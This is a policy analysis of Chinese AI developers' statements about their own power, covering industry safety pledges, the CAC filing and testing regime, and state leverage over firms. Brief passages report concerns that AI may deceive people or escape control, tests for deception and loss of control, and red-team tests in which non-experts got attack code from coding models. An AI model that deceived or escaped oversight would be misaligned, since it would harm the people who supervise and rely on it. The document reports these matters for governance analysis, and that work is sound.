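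Chen's speech was bold for the setting, and it shows that at least one DeepSeek researcher was willing to discuss an awkward subject in front of officials. In her Bloomberg column *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, Thorbecke (2025) noted that people rarely hear from DeepSeek and wrote that Chen had strayed onto a topic that Beijing had spent years trying to suppress.

Chen partly blamed the companies. He said that nobody can stop AI because some company will always press ahead, and that a company that wants excess profits from AI has to capture the value of the human work it replaces. He was blunter about the profit motive than Liang. But he also gave technology companies the job of protecting people from the result. He did not say who would appoint these guardians, or what people should do if one abused its position. He described helping to reshape the social order only as a duty,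 though it would be an enormous power for a private company.

Chen's forecast does not pass the test, because he describes the developer as the responsible party. It is still useful evidence about how a DeepSeek researcher thinks. He expects AI companies to become very important to society, and this seems to worry him much less than unemployment does.

Feng Ji, whose company Game Science makes the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, gave the clearest warning on that stage about company power. He asked whom AI would ultimately serve, and said it would be a huge risk if fewer and fewer companies held the advantages and used them to monopolise markets or push others around. He then offered DeepSeek as the solution, saying it had made him more optimistic because it gave its models away, charged far less than others and did not try to maximise its own interests.

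Just after this, the Geopolitechs transcript attributes to Chen a line rejecting a future in which the technology "gets concentrated in the hands of a few companies". The attribution may be a mistake, because the text then continues with the second of two challenges that Feng had promised to discuss. If Chen said the line, DeepSeek gets partial credit for opposing concentration in general. If Feng said it, it came from a game developer praising DeepSeek. Either way, Chen's next remarks of any length were about the technical limits of current AI.

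### Yan Junjie's case against monopoly

In a July 2025 keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, asked whether a single company would monopolise AI. He said that none would and gave three reasons. MiniMax (2025) published the text as *Everyone's AI*.

He first argued that different companies train their models for different qualities, such as reliability, emotional intelligence or imagination, so several kinds of model should survive. He added that advanced applications increasingly combine several specialised models, which makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. He also argued that open-source models were catching up fast with closed ones, even if the best might still be closed.

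The first reason is the most interesting, because Yan describes a developer's power without treating it as a problem. He says models behave differently because they reflect "the distinct values of the organizations behind them". Anthropic's constitution starts from the same fact, but Askell and colleagues conclude that a developer's intentions are a risk, while Yan concludes that users will have a choice. He may be right, but choice helps only if people can tell what values a model has and can switch easily. Even without a monopoly, five companies could each strongly influence their own users.

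His second reason is weaker, because one company can build all the specialised models in an application or own the system that assigns their tasks.

Yan ended by saying that AGI must serve the many and not the few, that no single company will achieve it alone, and that it "should belong to all of us". This is a general statement against monopoly, so it partly addresses the subject. But Yan didn't say what MiniMax would do if his forecast was wrong and one company, perhaps his own, moved far ahead. He also didn't apply the principle to control of MiniMax, where his own shares carry extra votes.

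Yan was also open about the feedback loop that Liang later described to investors. He said AI already produced or helped with more than 70% of MiniMax's code and 90% of its data analysis, and that better models were helping the company build still better ones. He did not connect this with monopoly, although it is one way a leading developer could stay ahead. He thought companies with enormous computing power were losing their advantage over those with less, because good research also depends on ideas and well-designed experiments.

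### Alibaba and DeepSeek staff in 2026

More recently, employees who are not founders have made similar remarks. In September 2026 the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu published a widely read essay about AI taking over the specialised programming he loves. Some readers took it as a comment on geopolitics or on the rivalry between AI companies, so he added a note denying that he wanted to set DeepSeek against Anthropic and other closed developers. According to 龙's paraphrase in *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏*, he stays at the company because he believes society should have open access to the most advanced AI, so that a handful of commercial oligarchs cannot monopolise it. This is one engineer's belief, and he counts DeepSeek among the remedies.

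Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, spoke at Wuzhen on November 3, 2026, where Wang Jian again moderated. According to 朱 (2026), in *三问AI开放共生*, Liu said that without open source the abilities of large models might have remained with "a few people and a few companies". He said Alibaba had opened up everyone's right to take part in creating AI as well as to use it. His team had released more than 460 models, which people had downloaded over four billion times. The local reporter 陈 (2026), in *全球开源领军者的“中国之约” AI时代如何修炼“内功心法”*, also reports that he credited open source with breaking a monopoly on computing power and opportunity.

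Alibaba is large enough that it would surely have been one of those few companies, but Liu Dayiheng did not say so. Altman likewise did not say that OpenAI would be among the handful of companies he warned about. Both remarks deserve partial credit, though Altman also accepted that OpenAI should be scrutinized, and a chief executive's words commit a company more than a project leader's do.

Liu Dayiheng was franker about the drawbacks of Alibaba's own approach. He said that a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and that others can strip out its safety training. He wanted more laws, industry rules and infrastructure to deal with this. Unlike Liang, he called for outside checks, but on people who might misuse the models, not on the company that makes them.

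On the same panel, Wang asked Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, why the company gives away its best models. Gao replied that he wanted AGI to arrive as soon as possible, because each year of delay might mean deaths that a new cancer treatment could have prevented. He said that keeping an invention from other companies would hold AGI back. He did not present openness as a defence against powerful developers.

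A statement from a founder would be stronger evidence than these. An obvious place to look for one is in interviews with the founders of Zhipu and Moonshot, and with Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI.

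## What did the December 2024 safety commitments promise, and what did they leave out?

Seven of the eight Chinese developers have signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), or AIIA commitments. The first 17 companies signed in December 2024, promising to test their models, secure their data and tell the public about risks. None of the six commitments covers what a developer could do with its own power over AI. This omission is not unique to China, since the international commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in Seoul seven months earlier don't cover it either.

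### An industry pledge with a ministry behind it

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a trade body with close ties to the state. Its secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Yu Xiaohui is president of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance. The ministry also guides the alliance, as Singer notes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025).

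CAICT helps write China's technical standards for AI, tests models for safety and checks on the companies' promises, so it has most of the tools needed to enforce the commitments. Its parent ministry also wants the industry to grow. According to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, the ministry official Gan Xiaobin addressed the alliance in February 2026 and called for both stronger self-regulation and help in making Chinese industry globally competitive. The alliance had 1,439 members by then.

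Some of the signatories are hard to recognise in English because the translator rendered their names literally. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, and "Volcano Engine" is ByteDance's cloud business. The other 14 signatories are Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu, Huawei, Ant, 01.AI, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, and two state-owned telecoms businesses, China Telecom's AI company and China Mobile.

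Moonshot is the only one of the eight developers missing from the list of signatories. StepFun, another start-up that builds large models, is also absent. A missing signature is weak evidence of indifference to safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that in July 2025 StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a statement by Chinese and foreign experts warning that future AI may deceive people and escape their control.

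### Six promises and four kinds of power

Each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety and to set up a team to assess risks. The team could limit every kind of developer power if it could stop a release or overrule the chief executive, but the companies do not promise it that authority. They also do not promise to protect employees who object. They do promise to manage risks throughout the "development and deployment life cycle", which would include models that only their own staff use. This is the closest any of the six promises comes to addressing a developer's power to use the best models first. But a company could assess the risks of such a model, as promised, and still use it however it liked.

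The companies promise to test how their models behave. Before each release or update, specialists will attack the model to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. The companies also promise to check large models' reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. These tests might catch a model that gives dangerous medical advice, but probably not one that steers people towards its maker's products or opinions, because the testers are looking for failures and that model would be working as intended. The testing also happens just before release, so a model that a company keeps to itself might never be tested.

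There is some dispute about what the companies mean by safe behaviour. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to a national standard for generative AI that puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. In the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville infers from this overlap that the signatories' idea of safety puts the party-state's political security first. The commitments contain no political rules, so his evidence is indirect. But the Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, and companies that worked on both texts are unlikely to have used it in two unrelated senses. If Colville is right, the testing promise limits a developer's power over its model's behaviour, but largely for the state's benefit.

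Two more promises are about security. The companies say they will encrypt business data, catch attempts to corrupt training data, and limit private information and uploaded files to "authorized use only". They also say they will test their systems against intruders and plan for emergencies. This protects users from thieves and leaks, but not from the developer, since the companies do not say who authorises use. These measures may even strengthen a developer's control over access, because nobody can use a well-guarded model without its owner's permission.

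The transparency commitment relates more obviously to power. The companies promise to publish each model's capabilities, suitable uses, limitations and risks, along with their own safety measures. This information helps customers choose between developers. But a company can keep the promise without revealing what it has trained its model to say about politics, whom it refuses to serve or how capable its unreleased models are.

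Finally, the companies promise research on frontier safety, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in robots and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Bias is relevant because a developer's preferences can reach millions of people through its models. The companies promise only to study bias and don't say what they will do if they find it. None of the six promises limits profit, the one kind of power Liang Wenfeng has said DeepSeek must restrain.

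### Who does the overseeing

In the preamble, the companies declare themselves "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders", which is the closest the commitments come to a check on them. A revision published in 2025 keeps this phrase in its English version, while its Chinese text has 接受社会各界监督, roughly "accept supervision from all parts of society", a stock phrase in Chinese public statements. Taken literally, it would cover users, workers and journalists as well as officials, but the alliance gives none of them a right to information, a way to complain or the power to impose penalties.

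In practice, CAICT is the most influential stakeholder. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), it asked the signatories to explain by March 15, 2025, how they were keeping their promises, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious, but noted that the commitments have no binding enforcement.

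CAICT also tests models itself. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the results CAICT published in November 2025 for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. CAICT rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Testers without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

This is outside scrutiny, and the results were not favorable to the companies. But CAICT has usually published its results anonymously, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* points out, so the public often can't tell which company did badly. CAICT also measured what other people could do with the models and did not examine what the developers could do with them.

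The commitments could still gain legal force. Singer points out that in 2019 and 2020, working groups of the alliance, led by CAICT officials, drafted recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This gives companies a reason to take voluntary promises seriously, but it may also discourage them from making one about their own power, since officials could later turn it into a rule.

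### How the Seoul commitments differ

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks. Singer found that the Chinese commitments use identical wording in places and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired them directly. The two differ most on what a company does when a model becomes too dangerous.

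| Subject | AIIA commitments (December 2024) | Seoul commitments (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limits | Each company sets "realistic" baselines | Each company sets thresholds for intolerable risk and explains them |
| A model that exceeds the limit | No specific promise | No further development or deployment unless the company can bring the risk below the threshold |
| Models still in training | Risk management across the whole life cycle | Risk assessment before and during training, "as appropriate" |
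| Outside scrutiny | "Oversight of all stakeholders" | Companies explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play |
| Open-source models | "Appropriate safety measures" | No specific promise |
| The developer's own power | No promise | No promise |

On paper, the Seoul promise to halt limits developers' power, because a company that gives up a model can neither use it privately nor sell it. If the Chinese drafters worked from the Seoul text, they chose to leave that promise out. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

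The promise is weaker than it looks because each company sets its own thresholds and consults its home government "as appropriate". Several signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also since weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

Neither group of companies promises anything specifically about its own power. The Seoul signatories come nearest when they promise safeguards against "insider threat", but these are meant to protect unreleased models, so the insider they have in mind is a disloyal employee, not the chief executive. They also leave "severe risks" undefined, so a company could in theory include its own excessive power, but it has not promised to.

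The AIIA commitments are weak evidence about how the seven Chinese signatories see their own power. A joint pledge contains only what every signatory will accept, so it is unlikely to include uncomfortable admissions. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, signed the Seoul commitments but discussed their own power elsewhere.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 in Seoul. The organisers had approached others before the summit, and Singer cautions that those companies did not necessarily stay away for lack of interest. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by February 7, 2025. The deadline for signatories to publish their safety frameworks was the Paris summit, three days later. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot had not joined by then, so they had not made the promise to halt.

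Western signatories did better than Chinese ones at publishing safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), all five Western companies it covers had published one, although the institute could not tell how far two of them had put theirs into practice. Elmgren and colleagues found that the three Chinese signatories had not fulfilled their commitments by October 2025.

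### The 2025 revision

On July 26, 2025, CAICT and its partners presented a revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and research institutes that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. The framework keeps the first five promises, rewrites the sixth and adds a seventh, on international cooperation and teaching people to use AI.

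The sixth promise now includes assessing the "abuse" of AI in frontier fields and preventing it in high-risk situations. The wording could cover abuse by a developer, but the drafters do not say whose abuse they mean. At the same session, Yu Xiaohui warned that people could misuse AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which may indicate what the drafters had in mind. They also deleted the references to bias and discrimination, which had been the original's closest thing to a promise about the values a developer builds into its models.

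They did not add risk thresholds either, although they were familiar with the idea. Elmgren and colleagues report that CnAISDA called in its founding document for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Chinese institutions were therefore willing to propose such thresholds internationally before they asked Chinese companies to commit to them.

By the time of the conference, five more companies had signed the original commitments: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. According to DGA Group's *AI State of Play* (2025), 18 of the 22 signatories disclosed how they were carrying out their promises. At least 13 of the original 17 must therefore have done so.

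These disclosures are less likely to acknowledge developers' power over AI than they first seem. CAICT and the alliance summarised them online as 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the practices relatively generic, with little detail about any one company. A company contributing to a shared list of good practices has no particular reason to discuss its own influence.

### Did DeepSeek refuse to sign again?

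Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments. The reader who called their article misleading replied that it was only the alliance's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet.

The reader seems to be right about the signatures. CnAISDA's members launched the revised text in their own name, and none of the founding members is a commercial developer. CAICT published it without a list of companies and said it would next work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. If "the second round" instead means the five companies that joined in 2025, DeepSeek had no reason to be among them because it had already signed in December 2024.

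But the revised text is more than a work plan. It calls itself a code of conduct and is written as a series of promises that only a company could keep, such as testing each model before release. So it is reasonable to ask whether DeepSeek accepts the new sixth and seventh promises, though neither would require the company to discuss its own power.

### New pledges on AI agents

In 2026 the alliance and CAICT turned to AI agents. In early February the alliance led an effort in which thirteen Chinese companies signed separate safety commitments on agents. It is unclear whether the alliance has also revised the general commitments since July 2025.

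That February, CAICT also widened its safety tests to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, although the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these. Three months earlier, it had given loss of control a medium-to-low priority, judging it very severe but unlikely in the near term. Even if the new tests showed that people can control a model, they would not show whether those people can be trusted.

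The most recent pledge comes a little closer to addressing developer power. On November 4, 2026, CAICT, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi and other organisations launched a "self-discipline convention" on agents at the Wuzhen conference, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The 20 founding organisations promise eight measures, including making different developers' agents work together and promoting fair access to basic agent technology.

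If efforts to make AI agents compatible succeed, customers will find it easier to leave any one developer, which would weaken that developer's control over access and ability to charge high prices. But compatibility is good for business because it gives each company's agents more places to work, so Alibaba and Tencent could support it without thinking that either has too much power.

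## How do algorithm registration and model filing work, and what do they check?

Signing a pledge is optional, but a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public normally has to complete two procedures with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, algorithms and public AI services. In algorithm registration, the company tells the CAC what kind of algorithm its service uses. Generative AI filing is much more demanding, because officials can test the model before the public uses it. Together, the procedures tightly restrict what a public model says, but they barely restrict what a company does with a model it doesn't release.

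Algorithm registration and model filing are easy to confuse because Chinese officials call both 备案, roughly "putting on record". The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes model filing for generative AI services as approval for the CAC's "algorithm registry", which belongs to algorithm registration.

### Algorithm registration

The older procedure began in March 2022, when rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. They apply to online services that use algorithms to generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or dispatch work, according to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to register. In plain terms, these are services that could sway what many people think or get them to act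 together. The rules do not define either phrase, so the owner of a popular app cannot safely assume the app is exempt.

China extended the registration requirement to chatbots in January 2023, when it began to regulate "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video. According to the law firm Han Kun, these later rules require both the company that runs such a service and the company that supplies the technology to register.

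A company must register its algorithm within ten working days of starting to provide a service. It gives the CAC its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report, and the text it proposes to make public. If the filing is complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a registration number. At this stage they check only for completeness and don't evaluate the algorithm's quality, though they can inspect it later and order changes. A company that registers with false information loses its registration and, in serious cases, pays a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), which is trivial for Alibaba or Tencent.

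The public sees much less than the CAC does. Anyone can look up registrations on a website that opened the day the rules took effect, according to the legal site China Justice Observer. A company must also display its registration number and link to the published entry. But the company writes the public description itself, and the rules do not require it to publish its self-assessment.

### Generative AI filing

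The stricter procedure rests on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Companies helped to soften these measures. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and output, a requirement the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible to meet. Scholars published objections, and large companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. Chinese developers therefore have some influence over their regulator, which is another kind of power they seldom discuss in public.

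The process resembles licensing, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Before launch, a developer must assess its model's safety and give regulators access to the model so they can verify the results. The provincial cyberspace office and the national CAC must both approve. By February 2026, filing in Beijing took two months on average, after the city introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

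A business does not need national approval if its app directly calls someone else's model that has already completed filing, for example through an API (a connection that lets one program use another). It registers with the local cyberspace office instead. A travel agency that adds a Qwen chatbot to its website would register this way. The app must name the model and show either the model's filing number or the app's own registration number.

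Filings have grown quickly. Companies completed 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024. They completed another 446 in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 apps or features had registered by the lighter route, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That is 497 new filings in ten months, already more than in all of 2025.

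These figures count approved services, not companies. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the process is without knowing how many applications officials rejected or how many models developers changed to get approval.

Not everyone complies. In July 2026 the law firm Merits & Tree reported that the first phase of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products. That is more than six times the number of services and apps that had completed either route by October, though a product can break many rules other than the filing requirement.

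### The 31 risks and the pass marks

Developers and officials judge a model against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. Older accounts often cite a technical document from February 2024 or a draft from May 2024 instead. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a translation of the final text by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The ten AIIA signatories that helped to write the standard include Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

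The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. In practice it is more than a recommendation, because its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process. But CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

The standard divides 31 risks into five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism or obscenity, and spreading harmful falsehoods.
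- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy.
- Two apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice, where an answer may be badly wrong or simply useless.

For the main test, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky answers, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. People check the answers to at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and software such as a keyword filter checks the answers to another sample of the same size. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

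A second test measures refusals. One bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and another has at least 500 that it should answer. The tester draws at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, so with 300 questions in each sample, it can make at most 15 mistakes on each. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer cannot pass by teaching its model to avoid the subject of China.

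A model could fail every question on the five commercial risks and still comfortably reach the 90% pass mark if it did well on the rest, because those risks need only 100 questions between them, or 5% of the smallest permitted question bank. On paper, the same is true of any single political risk, which needs only 50 questions. But a developer would be unwise to rely on this for political risks, because regulators also check models themselves. According to the Carnegie Endowment, specialised CAC teams have audited models with a strong focus on sensitive political questions.

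### One chatbot from training data to launch

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to train its own model and offer it as a chatbot.

The checks start with the start-up's data. Before collecting text from a website, the start-up examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" material, it may not collect from that site. It checks again after collection and then filters all the data. An assessor later inspects at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% must be clean. In a software check of at least a tenth of the data, 98% must be clean. The start-up must also record where the data came from, get consent to use personal information, and combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data.

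People then label examples to teach the model how to answer. The start-up trains and tests these workers, and at least one reviewer approves every label that concerns safety. During training, engineers treat the safety of the model's answers as a main measure of quality. They also look for backdoors, hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

When the model is ready, the start-up runs the question tests and submits the results to the Zhejiang provincial cyberspace office. Officials there also test the model themselves. The start-up can open the chatbot to the public only after the CAC in Beijing also approves. It displays its filing number and, within ten working days, registers the algorithm under the 2022 rules if it has not already done so.

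After launch, the start-up must monitor what people type, suspend users who repeatedly enter banned content, and employ enough staff to watch over the service. It must update its list of at least 10,000 banned keywords every week and its test questions every month. It must also repeat its own safety assessment after an important change to the model.

Users must also be able to complain, learn about the chatbot's limitations, and stop the company from training on their conversations, ideally in no more than four clicks. These requirements limit what the developer can do to its users, but the developer still chooses the model's purpose and personality.

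### What the rules do to a model's answers

Baidu's Ernie showed the effects early on. When testers asked it about the Tiananmen crackdown or human rights in Xinjiang in 2023, it refused to answer, suggested another topic or restarted the chat, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

Later models refused to answer less often but steered their answers more. Researchers at the University of Southern California gave DeepSeek's R1 model more than 600 questions that the Chinese government would consider sensitive. The model gave no answer to fewer than 2% of them, but in over 11% of cases its answer did not match the question or its written reasoning, and the researchers often found propaganda-like language. The China Media Project got Alibaba's Qwen3 to list the points it would follow when describing China's international reputation, and one was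 to "avoid any negative or critical statements".

The refusal test may be one reason for this pattern. A developer fails if its model answers too many forbidden questions or refuses too many permitted ones about China, so the safest solution is to train the model to give an approved answer. This is an inference, and the R1 tests came before the current standard took effect, though the Interim Measures already required content to uphold core socialist values.

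ChinaFile reports that DeepSeek's censorship applies mainly to its own app and website, and that people who run the model on their own computers can avoid much of it. Some bias remains because it comes from training.

The state therefore makes many of the decisions about political speech that Anthropic makes for Claude. A Chinese developer might sincerely feel it has little power over what its model says about Taiwan. It still has a lot of power over how the model advises a lonely teenager or recommends a product, because the tests limit those answers but don't prescribe them.

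### Which powers do the rules reach?

| Developer power | What the rules require | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Setting how models behave | Pass tests for 31 risks, promote "mainstream value orientations", and do not manipulate rankings or public opinion | Personality, tone and advice within those limits |
| Deciding who gets access | Get approval before a public launch and suspend users who repeatedly enter banned content | Which customers to serve and when to apply for approval |
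| Using the best models first | Check the data and security of models meant for the public | How to use a model that the public cannot yet use |
| Collecting the profit | Do not charge people unreasonably different prices based on their habits | How much to earn and what to do with it |

The 2022 rules describe one form of company power more clearly than the companies do. Article 14 forbids services from using algorithms to hide information, over-recommend it, manipulate search results or control lists of trending topics in order to influence public opinion or escape supervision. This article covers misuse by the company itself rather than by criminals who use its product. Chinese regulators have therefore recognised that whoever runs an algorithm can use it to shape what people believe.

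Yet Article 11 of the same rules requires companies to display content that fits mainstream values on front pages and in trending topics. The party-state objects to companies steering public opinion only when they do so for their own ends. The rules therefore give partial protection to a citizen who worries about anyone having that much influence, because they restrict companies but not the state.

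The rules mostly leave developers in control of who can use their models. Officials decide whether a chatbot may open to the public, but the rules do not require its owner to serve a particular customer or explain a refusal. The lighter route may strengthen the largest developers a little, because a small business can avoid national review by building on one of their models, but it then depends on that developer's prices and terms.

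The largest gap is internal use. The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content "to the public", and Concordia AI describes the duty to file as applying to publicly available chatbots and image generators. A model used only by its maker's staff is not covered. Liang Wenfeng's stated goal is to make models useful to DeepSeek first, which suggests that DeepSeek might use a much stronger model to design the next one before releasing it. If it did so for a year, these procedures would not require it to tell the CAC during that time. Officials would get access only when DeepSeek wanted to launch the model. They could then examine its training records, but DeepSeek would already have benefited from a year's use.

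The tests would also miss much of what makes such a model powerful, such as how well it can write software, find security flaws or do research, because they measure only whether its answers are acceptable. The 2024 technical document mentioned long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, as Concordia AI noted, but the standard's 31 risks include none of these.

The two procedures also do not determine who controls the company. Algorithm registration identifies the provider but not the people behind it. The 2022 rules call for an internal review of technology ethics but do not give the reviewers a veto over management. The standard requires someone to be in charge of intellectual property in training data, and different people to label data and check the labels, but it does not divide the chief executive's powers in a similar way. The party-state can influence such matters informally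 and through ownership, but these means are not part of filing.

### New rules and proposals in 2026

The CAC has begun to add rules for particular products. In April 2026, it and four other departments issued measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interaction, such as digital companions. The measures took effect in July. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that providers must manage security from deployment to the end of the service and may not give users' interaction data to third parties. The ban on sharing data limits one way to profit from intimate conversations, but does not by itself stop the provider from learning a great deal about its users. The first phone-based AI services also completed filing in July.

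Pre-release testing of what models can do is at an earlier stage. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities started building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026. It addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are confident but false answers. The benchmark binds developers only if a regulator makes the results a condition of release.

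That same month, Xi Jinping raised expectations of tighter rules in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He referred to the danger of losing control of AI and called for new laws, risk-monitoring systems and emergency plans. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another consultancy, was more cautious. She wrote that China still regulated mainly applications and placed only modest requirements on the underlying models, and that it was unclear whether action would follow.

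The CAC published an initiative on the global governance of AI agents at the time of the conference. It includes a section on respecting different countries' systems, so it is closer to diplomacy than to a test that DeepSeek or Alibaba would have to pass.

A broader law could go further. On November 3, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it would speed up AI legislation. Caixin noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Wang Ruomeng, a commission official, promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI and said developers should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the news site Phoenix. He also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can experiment under lighter rules.

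If lawmakers apply the phrase "whole life cycle" to models that a company is still training or using only internally, the state could begin to supervise the company's power to use the best models before anyone else does. Even very demanding capability tests would come too late for that if the duty remained tied to a public launch.

EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes another proposal, in which the commerce and science ministries would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list but leave some digital services outside the controls on large models. Officials would then have more say over which foreigners receive the technology itself. A developer could lose some of its power over access, but that power would go to the state rather than to the developer's users.

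### Does filing explain the silence?

A developer that has satisfied the regulator may see no use in a safety framework, and may also see little reason to tell the public how it restrains itself. This is an inference, but filing makes it plausible, because the company wins approval with test results and records that the public never sees.

The filing process explains developers' silence about their models' answers better than their silence about their own power. Officials ask at length about forbidden content, so a developer may feel that it has dealt with that subject by filing. The requirements do not cover what the developer will do with an unreleased model or who can overrule its founder, so filing cannot settle those questions. MiniMax also told investors that advanced AI might learn to deceive people, which is not among the standard's 31 risks. Having to file evidently did not stop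 it from discussing dangers that the regulator does not test for.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese companies used to have fairly wide latitude to set their own policies on the risks of advanced AI, but they may hesitate to depart from the party's unstated norms as it pays them more attention. That would discourage a company from speaking even where no form or test applies.

What DeepSeek and MiniMax tell foreign users can help separate these explanations. Both companies have many users outside China, where a CAC filing number reassures few people and may worry some. If filing were the main reason for their silence, they should be more willing to explain to these users how they limit their own power. If they say as little in English as in Chinese, the main reason is probably something else.

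## What other hold does the party-state have over the companies?

Besides handling model filings, the Chinese party-state can halt a company's share sale, undo a takeover, buy into a company or stop its staff from travelling abroad. It has openly done the first three since 2020, and press reports say it now does the fourth. It could probably use these powers to break any Chinese AI company that defied it. There is much less evidence that fear of such action explains why the companies do not discuss their own power.

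### Jack Ma and the crackdown

On October 24, 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. Ma also controlled Ant Group, the owner of the payment app Alipay. Ant was about to raise roughly $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest initial public offering in history. Regulators summoned Ma on November 2. On November 3, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months.

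In December 2020 the party's leaders called for stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any large private company. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for pressing merchants to sell only on its platforms. That summer the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. The Carnegie Endowment adds that state bodies took board seats at some technology companies and that the government was willing to gut whole industries, such as for-profit tutoring.

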